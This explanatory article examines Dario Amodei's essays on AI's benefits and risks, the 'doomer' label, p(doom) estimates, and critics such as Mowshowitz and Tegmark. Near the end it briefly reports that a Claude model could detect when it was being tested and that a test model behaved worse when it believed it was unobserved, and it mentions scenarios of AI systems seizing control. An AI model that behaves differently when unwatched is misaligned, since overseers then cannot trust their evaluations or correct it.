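# Why Dario Amodei pairs warnings of AI catastrophe with promises of its benefits

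## Amodei, his essays and the word "doomer"

Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he also writes at length about the diseases it could cure and the poverty it could end. Some of his critics call him a "doomer", a mostly dismissive name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He has objected to the name since at least 2024.

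### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and computational neuroscience, according to Sherwood News's *Another AI manifesto just dropped*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he began his career hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, and that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to find them. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks. He later left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president.

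Anthropic sells AI models and says it exists to make AI safe. The company has called this a "peculiar position", since it thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. Lawfare quotes its defense, which is a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

Amodei adds a mechanism he calls the "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

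Anthropic has done well as a business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. In September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei therefore has a large financial interest in the technology he warns about, which affects how people hear both his warnings and his promises.

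### Five essays and one definition

Most of what Amodei has to say on the two subjects is in five essays on his own website:

- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, the benefits essay, about 14,000 words. Amodei sketches what AI could do for health, mental illness, poverty, government and work if everything goes right.
- January 26, 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, the risk essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, gives the length in his headline. Amodei maps the dangers and begins what he calls a battle plan against them.
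- June 2026: *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about 5,800 words. Amodei goes through five areas of policy and proposes that independent testers examine the strongest models before release, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft.
- September 12, 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first pacing essay, 3,800 words by the count of Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and sets out three steps for doing it.
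- November 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the second pacing essay. Amodei outlines a law for the companies building the most advanced models, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI.

The benefits essay and the risk essay are about the same technology, which Amodei calls "powerful AI" because he dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence. He defined it in 2024 and repeated the definition in the risk essay. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as a keyboard, video and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly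 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or on one job together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away, or possibly much further. That June he wrote that such a system was likely if existing trends held for another year or two.

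Amodei uses the same definition in both essays, so an AI too weak to worry him in the way the risk essay describes would also be too weak to deliver the cures in the benefits essay. He could still write about only the harm or only the good, but by his own account both would come from the same system at about the same time.

### What "doomer" means

The word "doomer" predates the argument about AI. By February 2005, people on an internet forum about "peak oil", the idea that oil production would soon reach its maximum and then fall, were sorting one another into optimists, moderates and doomers. Doomers believed that the decline would wreck the economy, or even civilization. People soon disagreed about who counted as one. In March 2005 one poster told the author of an alarming book that he was a fighter, not a doomer, because nobody who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble.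 Two decades later, Amodei made much the same distinction.

People then applied the word to other disasters. According to *Mapping out the tribes of climate*, an essay on nadia.xyz, it became popular in 2018 because of a meme from the anonymous message board 4chan, as public alarm about climate change rose sharply.

The word "doomer" took hold in the AI debate in 2023. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked "doomers" in a 7,000-word manifesto, as Gordon (2023) reported in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*. In November, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Andreessen attacked the "doomer" movement again in a burst of posts, which Lichtenberg (2023) described in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen is a leading accelerationist, someone who wants AI built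 as fast as possible and sees most safety rules as harmful. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" and have done much to spread the word.

A second term, "p(doom)", came from people worried about AI and means a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and on the forum LessWrong, where someone seems to have used it as early as 2009, and it reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Estimates vary widely. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), gave 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10–25% for Amodei. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

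Numbers like these do not explain who gets called a doomer. Amodei's figure is about as high as Musk's, and Musk is not the usual target of the label. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how its writer first had a threshold of 80% in mind, far above Amodei's figure, then asked a few people at a party what the word meant and got different answers. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he replied "I really hate that term", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025), but then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

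The word "doomer" often suggests fatalism, which fits the AI debate poorly. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry from a list of common questions about AI safety, separates several senses of the word. In one, a doomer thinks extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. According to the entry, that sense is common in arguments about climate change but uncommon among people worried about AI. It adds that many so-called AI doomers are optimistic about technology in general but make an exception for AI. So enthusiasm for cures and growth does not by itself distinguish Amodei from the people he does not want to be confused with.

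The forum post better explains how the label affects a conversation. If someone says "I think this will probably go badly, for these reasons", others can answer the claim. Calling the speaker a doomer puts him in a tribe, which lets listeners skip his reasons. The writer is also reminded of "OK boomer", and notes that outsiders apply the word far more often than people apply it to themselves.

### What the label costs

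In Washington, "doomer" has become a term of political attack. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in September 2026 Trump told a hall of technology executives by speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Later that month, a memo tying Amodei to "the AI-doom pipeline" circulated in the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who was not on the White House staff wrote it. The memo mainly attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and has close ties to AI safety research. Amodei says he is not a member of the movement.

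Some months before the memo, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, and officials advised against it. One of them told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. The word "doomer" doesn't fully explain that response, because the same officials thought Anthropic had too many Democrats on its staff, and the company had fallen out with the administration over other issues. But the label gives people who already dislike a company a simple reason to ignore its advice.

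The commercial cost is harder to measure. Curi and Caputo call the political attacks a worry for investors ahead of the share sale. Some people also suspect that Anthropic's warnings are marketing. When one of its senior researchers publicly put the risk of extinction above 10% in September 2026, many people took the post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the first pacing essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's work on risk gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. The accusations of hype and doomerism are hard to reconcile, because a doomer believes the warnings too strongly and a marketer may not believe them at all.

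### Three things called hope

"Hope" is as ambiguous as "doom". When Amodei writes hopefully about AI, he may be doing one of three things, which can affect readers quite differently.

One is the belief that AI could bring great benefits. The plainest example is Amodei's guess in the benefits essay that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He says at the start that he is describing a world in which everything goes right, so he doesn't estimate there how likely that is.

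Another is hope that people can act to reduce the danger, which researchers on persuasion call efficacy. In the second pacing essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that with the right choices people can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reported that his optimism in the risk essay likewise depends on AI leaders and governments being candid and taking the threats more seriously.

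The last is a forecast that all will go well. Andreessen makes it when he says that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", a line Truthdig quotes in *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Amodei's forecast is more hedged. He gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as TechRadar reported in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*.

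An invented example keeps these apart. Suppose someone thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if governments and companies take strong precautions and 45% if they do not, and thinks the two cases equally likely. That person's p(doom) is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%.

The 25% is the forecast, and the gap of 40 percentage points between acting and not acting reflects the hope that action works. The hope of benefits is not part of the calculation, because it concerns how good life would be in the other 75% of cases. Someone who thought precautions made no difference could also forecast 25%, with no gap, but would have no reason to take them.

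Accelerationists forecast a good outcome, expect great benefits and see little danger that action could reduce. A fatalist may grant that AI could cure cancer and still think nothing can prevent disaster. Amodei believes most strongly in the benefits and in people's ability to reduce the danger, and his forecast is mixed. Readers do not always separate the forecast, the benefits and the effect of action, and his wording sometimes makes that hard. When he writes in the risk essay that he believes deeply in humanity's "ability to prevail", he could mean that people can win or that they probably will.

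### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that Amodei's promises make his warnings more believable. Because he expects AI to cure most diseases, he is hard to dismiss as someone who was always going to object to the technology. The promises also give listeners a reason to want the danger dealt with.

The rival hypothesis is that the promises weaken the warnings. A listener may reason that nobody would keep building something truly dangerous, or may hear one long advertisement for a very powerful product. Trent takes roughly the second view, saying that "existential risk" already is Anthropic's marketing department. From the opposite side, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was trying to be helpful but also narrowing the range of actions people would consider and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

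If the promises help, people who read them alongside the warnings should trust Amodei more than people who read only the warnings, be at least as worried, and be readier to support rules on AI. If the promises hurt, those who read both should be calmer, or surer that they have heard a sales pitch. The promises could also help with some readers and hurt with others. For example, the promised cures may reassure a senator but make a safety researcher stop listening.

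## What the benefits essay promises and why he wrote it

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, named after a poem by Richard Brautigan, in October 2024. He begins by writing that people sometimes take him for a pessimist or "doomer" who expects AI to be mostly bad, because he talks so much about its risks. He says he doesn't think that at all, and that one of his main reasons for focusing on the risks is that they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally good future.

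This makes the benefits part of his case for caution. Someone who expected little good from AI could ask companies to stop building it. Amodei expects great benefits, including the cures, and a catastrophe would deprive the world of them too. But the sentence implies that the good future will come about more or less on its own once people have dealt with the risks, and parts of the essay contradict that.

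### Why he had said so little about the benefits

Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the upside. First, he thought writing about the risks would make more difference, because market forces will bring the technology and many of its benefits whatever he writes, while people's choices can greatly change how likely the risks are. Second, he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", which is traders' slang for praising what you own. Third, he dislikes the grandiose way some AI leaders talk about the future, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Fourth, he thinks writing about radical AI futures often has a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, that makes the claims seem unreal and puts most readers off.

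He then writes about the benefits anyway, promising to do his best to avoid these pitfalls. His reasons for silence therefore also serve as rules for the essay: keep most of the effort for the risks, and avoid advertising, preaching and science fiction.

Amodei broke the silence because he thinks fear can motivate people, but "it's not enough: we need hope as well". He argues that people need something to fight for that will make them rise above their squabbles, and that a plan for putting out fires doesn't give them that. In his later risk essay, he repeated this reason and added that accelerationists and AI safety advocates had both, oddly, failed to give people something to fight for.

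He offers no evidence that fear falls short, a claim that experiments could test. The hope he describes is also mostly hope for AI's benefits, so a reader could finish the essay hoping for a cure for cancer and still not know whether anyone can make AI safer. He expresses hope that action works mainly in his point about leverage, where he says that people's actions can change the odds.

### What intelligence can't speed up

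Amodei asks what could happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, leaving aside when that will be. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments and hardware take time. He also rejects the opposite idea, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising it seriously.

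To get between the two he borrows from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, he suggests, people should ask how much a task gains from extra intelligence and what holds it back once intelligence is plentiful. His list has five items:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
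- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could foresee the motion of three bodies pulling on one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials, habits and government decisions. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked, and regulation or misplaced fear still held them back.
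- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical law to hold intelligence back at first and then matter less and less. An AI might design a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, for example, or help improve the clinical trial system. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine, because the other limits will still be there.

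### A century of medicine in a decade

The central forecast concerns biology. Amodei starts from the observation that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. They are mostly general tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He then argues that more and better minds could produce such tools ten times as fast. Over 5 to 10 years that gives

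10 × 5 = 50 to 10 × 10 = 100 years of ordinary progress,

which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

He gives several reasons for the factor of ten. The same few researchers often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI copies could pursue them at once. He doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup, because some experiments must follow others and things rarely work the first time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one.

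These grounds are reasonable but not strong. Researchers who succeed once get more money and better staff, so repeated success doesn't prove that talent is what's scarce. It's also much harder to say how many discoveries like CRISPR could be made now than to see in hindsight that CRISPR could have been found earlier. Amodei guesses hundreds, based partly on his own experience as a biologist.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, the obvious bottleneck, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. When something works very well, regulators move faster, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which took nine months. He thinks roughly a year per drug would be fast enough, with many drugs in trials at once.

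From this he expects that doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, that most cancer will disappear, and that most genetic disease and Alzheimer's will become preventable. He warns that he used no rigorous method and that the details will be wrong. His cancer forecast extends an existing trend. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and after a century at that pace they would be about 13% of today's level (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), so "most cancer" is a fair extrapolation. But he also says that reductions of 95% or more, in both deaths and new cases, seem possible. At 2% a year, deaths would take nearly 150 years to fall that far, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

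The essay's boldest proposal is a human lifespan of about 150 years. Life expectancy rose from around 40 to around 75 in the 20th century, and Amodei suggests that a compressed 21st century could double it again. He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing aging. To support the idea, he cites drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50% and turtles that live for 200 years.

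### The other four areas

He applies the same method to mental illness, then to poverty, to peace and government, and to work. His confidence drops as he goes.

| Area | What he thinks could happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Most of the disease list above, and perhaps a doubled lifespan | Most confident |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, including depression, addiction and schizophrenia; better mood and focus for everyone else | Nearly as confident, though he is no expert in psychiatry |
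| Poverty | About half of the health gains reach even the poorest countries; the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health; calls the growth rate a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and government | Democracies lead in AI; fairer courts and better public services | Sees no strong reason why AI should favor democracy or peace |
| Work and meaning | People stay employed for a while, then society needs a new kind of economy | Has no clear answers |

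The order follows from his list of limits. Medicine is mostly limited by slow experiments and poor data, which intelligence can partly get around. Poverty, war and employment depend on what other people do, and clever arguments don't persuade corrupt officials or hostile governments. So the opening claim, that only the risks stand between humanity and a good future, fits medicine much better than the rest. On democracy, he writes that people will have to fight for the outcome and that success is perhaps not even likely.

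Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. At his figure of 20% annual growth, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. He says the region would reach China's present level, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years, but at that rate it would take about ten, even if the population didn't grow. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, at $75,000. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000 a head, and most developing countries are well below that. He calls this a goal and says it won't happen by default.

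He expects that while AI can do only 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and earn more for it. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so good and so cheap that this stops being true. Society might then pay everyone a basic income, or let AI systems run the economy and distribute resources, and he sees many problems with both. He worries less about people losing their sense of meaning, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and it doesn't seem to bother them.

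### What "if everything goes right" assumes away

Amodei admits at the end of the essay that he doesn't know if a world in which everything goes right is realistic. The largest problem he sets aside is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. He deals with it in a parenthesis under the heading of human constraints, where he notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

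That parenthesis lets Amodei assume that millions of copies of a system smarter than any Nobel laureate will work on cancer because somebody asked them to. Part of his forecast of how fast progress will come also depends on it, since clinical trial laws and people's choices slow an AI down only if it respects them.

In *AI #86*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's essay a mostly good account of what people could do with powerful AI if the world stayed relatively normal for years and the problems of control and alignment were solved. He headed one part of his commentary "Assuming the Can Opener", after the joke about a stranded economist with a tin of food who begins by assuming a can opener. He also remarked that the more concrete Amodei's examples become, the more the country of geniuses resembles a mere tool.

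Other readers thought the best case was frightening in itself. In *Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a LessWrong user swaps the roles, imagining humans inside a data center run by less intelligent beings. With careful planning, the humans might well take control of the world outside. The user also asks what bad actors who seized the data center could force the AI geniuses to do. Amodei would agree that these are real dangers, but he left them for another essay, and "Machines of Loving Grace" has only a few sentences about them in 14,000 words.

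### How well he keeps his own rules

Of his rules, Amodei comes closest to keeping the one on leverage, since he says he and Anthropic will probably go on talking mostly about risks and the essay was an exception. But by his own reasoning, the benefits worth writing about are those that won't come by themselves, such as growth in poor countries and stronger democracies. He is most detailed and confident about medicine, where market forces will bring much of the progress anyway.

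As for propaganda, Amodei doesn't pitch any Anthropic product, and he hedges far more than an advertiser would. But he is still the head of an AI company telling the public how wonderful AI will be, and readers have disagreed about whether the essay is advertising. It won over the lawyer Ralph Losey, who in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* rejected the cynics who saw only a sales pitch and contrasted Amodei with Sam Altman, whom he called a salesman. Losey trusted the promises partly because Amodei was known for gloomy warnings, which is the reverse of the idea that promises make warnings more believable. He also concluded that a cynical focus on what can go wrong never produces progress, which is not quite the lesson Amodei wanted to teach.

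Amodei partly follows his rule against grandiosity. He never presents Anthropic as the savior, and says repeatedly that everyone will have to do their part. But he predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears", and he calls the vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". These phrases, along with a title about grace and a passage on living as long as one wants, come close to the religious tone he had just complained about. He set himself a similar rule in the risk essay, against quasi-religious talk of doom.

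Amodei breaks his own rule against science fiction. He leaves out space travel and puts mind uploading beyond the 5 to 10 years he covers, but he ends with a discussion of *The Player of Games*, Iain M. Banks's novel about a benevolent civilization called the Culture, and admits in a footnote that this breaks the rule. He doesn't mention that he had already suggested an economy run on "Whuffie points", a currency from a Cory Doctorow novel.

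### The complaint that he had not written the other essay

One commenter on LessWrong objected mainly to what Amodei had left out of his writing. The commenter reported searching Anthropic's website and Amodei's own and finding the word "extinction" on neither. Anthropic wrote instead of "catastrophic" risks, a word that can cover damage of $100 million. Yet Amodei had written a long, careful essay for the general public on how AI could help with health and poverty. The commenter suspected that he was filtering his beliefs and sharing only the optimistic ones.

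One defender pointed out that Amodei had treated existential risk as a serious possibility in written testimony to Congress in July 2023, and that he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Another argued that the essay was deliberately not about misalignment, and that a public essay can't carry much nuance because careless readers miss it and hostile ones exploit it. The critic replied that this might excuse one essay but didn't explain everything else Anthropic had published.

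The complaint was fair in October 2024, because Amodei's testimony and his signature on a short statement were not a careful explanation for ordinary readers. The commenter had suggested, clearly without believing it, that Amodei might just be doing things in the wrong order and would soon write about the dangers as thoroughly. Fifteen months later he published the risk essay, which is longer than the benefits essay. That weakens the charge that he meant to hide the danger, though for more than a year the only detailed account he had given the public was of the good outcome.

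Another comment in the same discussion was that the essay mixed predictions with a call to action, so Amodei was describing a future partly to bring it about. This makes its predictions hard to judge, because he can defend a missed forecast as a goal that people failed to pursue.

### Tegmark's reply

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to the essay on October 13, 2024. He barely discussed the medical forecasts and mainly criticized the section on peace, where Amodei recommends an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared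 civilian nuclear technology.

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) treats "scaling quickly" as racing. Tegmark argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. His argument depends on one premise, that companies will build AI smarter than people before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks it highly unlikely that the control problem will be solved in time, and challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan. He points out that Amodei accepts that such machines could take over, and differs only in predicting that their makers will keep control.

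Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Governments would license it much as they license drugs and aircraft. More general systems would have to wait until their makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as nuclear engineers must. He thought tools could deliver nearly everything people are excited about, and that the rest would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

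Tegmark and Amodei both cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and had just won its creators a Nobel Prize. Tegmark uses it to show how much a controllable tool can do. Amodei calls it a proof of principle from a narrow tool, and says he is describing a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs the people and robots who run them, and invents new methods. His factor of ten comes from speeding up the whole research process, so if he is right, tools alone would be slower. Neither man estimated how much slower, although the case for taking the larger risk depends heavily on the difference.

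Amodei also has a political reason for speed. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism was "too terrible to contemplate". A commenter under Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was between people who fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control, and so want democracies to hurry, and people who fear loss of control more. But by September 2026 Amodei was asking companies to slow down.

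The military half of the entente also looks different after two years. By March 2026 Anthropic's technology was running on classified military networks, and the American military had reportedly used it in strikes on Venezuela and Iran. That month The Atlantic linked the utopian hopes of the nuclear age to those of AI, according to *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), from the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt.

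### What anyone can check by December 2026

Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI but hedged it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took the hedge as an admission that he had no clear timeline. Parts of his definition were met that year. He wrote that such a system could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

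Mathematics is an easy case for his theory, though. A proof needs no cell cultures, volunteers or regulators, so hardly any of his five limits applies. The new proofs support his expectations of AI's raw ability, but they are weak evidence of whether biologists will make discoveries like CRISPR ten times as often.

By his own account, Amodei's 5 to 10 years for medical progress haven't started either, since in June 2026 he still spoke of powerful AI as another year or two away. If it arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, that period will end between 2032 and 2038. In the benefits essay he had imagined the whole list coming true 7 to 12 years after 2024, between 2031 and 2036.

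The evidence on Amodei's medical promises is still early. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with ChatGPT's assistance, checked those promises in June. One of his examples is a 12-week trial, in 71 patients, of a drug aimed at a target that AI had discovered. He judged the trial promising but not definitive. Another is a vaccine against a whole family of coronaviruses, which researchers at Cambridge and the company DIOSynVax designed with AI and tested in 39 healthy volunteers. Small trials like these show that AI can help to get a treatment as far as human testing, but not that it can cure most diseases. They also can't refute Amodei, because the treatments were developed with weaker AI than the kind he was writing about.

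On his reasoning, the first sign that he was right should be general tools like CRISPR appearing at something like ten a year instead of one. Next should come drugs with effects so large that small, quick trials can detect them, and only later cured diseases. If powerful AI exists for several years and neither of the first two happens, his forecast is in doubt, even if some AI-designed drugs reach patients. His prediction of a doubled lifespan will take longest to check. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists could achieve it within the 5 to 10 years and not yet know that they had.

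## His case against doomerism and religious language

Amodei opens the risk essay with three rules for discussing the dangers of AI: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. He is partly telling readers how he means to behave, but he is also judging people who had warned about AI more loudly than he had, and several of them took it that way.

### The three rules

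Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". In a footnote, he connects this to his complaint in the benefits essay about AI leaders who talk like prophets. He writes that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". He recalls that his remedy in 2024 was to be concrete and avoid grandiosity.

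Someone can be a doomer in one sense but not the other. A person could calmly conclude, after years of technical work, that nothing will prevent disaster, and a campaigner could preach like a prophet while thinking disaster is quite easy to avoid.

Amodei says he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", since AI may advance more slowly than he expects, some or all of the risks may never appear, and there may be others he hasn't thought of. Mowshowitz agreed that AI may advance more slowly, and put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%. But he replied that the dangers will exist once AI is advanced enough, and the hope is that people will deal with them. If he is right, looking for the dangers, which is a sensible first step when they may not exist, isn't enough, because somebody also has to remove them.

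The rule about surgical intervention applies mostly to governments. Amodei calls voluntary precautions by companies a "no-brainer". He thinks laws are also necessary, but warns that they can destroy economic value, bind people who doubt the risks and might be right, and often backfire. He therefore wants laws to be simple and impose as little burden as possible. His examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He sees "a decent chance" that governments will eventually need to do much more, but thinks they should do so only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

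Harlan Stewart thought this reversed the burden of proof. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Stewart's comparison of Amodei's position with Anthropic's in 2023, when the company wrote that it should always act as if AI might turn out to be very hard to make safe, unless it had enough evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wanted more evidence of danger before governments did anything drastic.

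The two positions are consistent if Amodei applies one standard to his own company and another to laws that bind everyone. He says as much, writing that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to pay significant costs. But he also writes that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk, which is why he wants laws. So he asks for more evidence before passing laws than before Anthropic acts, even though he thinks laws are needed more.

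His account of how AI goes wrong makes waiting for evidence look even riskier. He thinks training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, and people may notice some of them only when it is too late. He also reports that one Claude model could tell when Anthropic was testing it, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers made it believe nobody was evaluating it. An AI that behaves this way might give no clear warning.

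### How the backlash came about, in his account

Amodei's reason for avoiding doomerism is a short history of what went wrong:

1. In 2023 and 2024, when worry about AI was at its peak, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts.
2. They used off-putting language that sounded like religion or science fiction.
3. They called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.
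4. A backlash followed, and AI risk became a polarized issue on which politicians could agree on nothing. By 2025–2026, AI's opportunities and not its risks were driving many political decisions.

He says it was clear even then that the backlash was inevitable. But he presents the start of this story as his impression. He doesn't name anyone or cite a post, poll or vote.

Worry about AI did peak around that time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls an open letter calling for a pause in AI development that drew more than 30,000 signatures, draft bills to constrain the most powerful models, and the field's "godfathers" touring the world with warnings. Amodei himself had signed the best-known warning of 2023, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, as Michigan Public (2025) noted.

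Some warnings about AI were also sensational. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* singles out Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI. In March 2023 Harris told a room of leaders that AI is to everything else what nuclear weapons are to the physical world. Steven Levy of WIRED complained that it was hard to think clearly about AI "if it's presented as the apocalypse", which is the kind of reaction Amodei has in mind. But the article criticizes company chiefs as well as activists, accusing Sam Altman of apocalyptic marketing for OpenAI's products.

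The evidence on language is mixed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, includes a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) thought these were its best chapters, so science fiction doesn't put everyone off. The religious language often comes from outsiders, so people who think AI risk sounds like a cult may have got the idea from its critics. The same reviewer likened the book's superintelligence to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous god, and Altman has called Yudkowsky "a little bit of a prophet of doom".

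Mowshowitz concedes much of the point about extreme demands. He thought at the time that the pause letter was a mistake and that several draft bills would have applied to models that were too small, and he thinks some private campaigners overreached. But he says overreach happens in every political movement, and that most of the people involved have been "extraordinarily restrained". What counts as extreme has also changed. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and by September 2026 Amodei himself was asking companies to slow down.

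The weakest part of the history is its claim about what caused the backlash. Mowshowitz mainly blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, who in his view talk far more sensationally than the people they attack, as when Marc Andreessen called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He also blames the passage of time, since people treat not having died yet as proof that a warning was overblown. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggests that people simply began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete's note on a feature in MIT Technology Review, describes later setbacks, including talk of an AI bubble and a disappointing GPT-5. All of these could have happened even if every activist had spoken soberly.

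The timing doesn't much support Amodei's explanation either. Andreessen published his manifesto against "doomers" in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, a single sentence that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was about as sober as such a warning can be, which suggests that Andreessen objected to the claim itself, not just to how some people put it.

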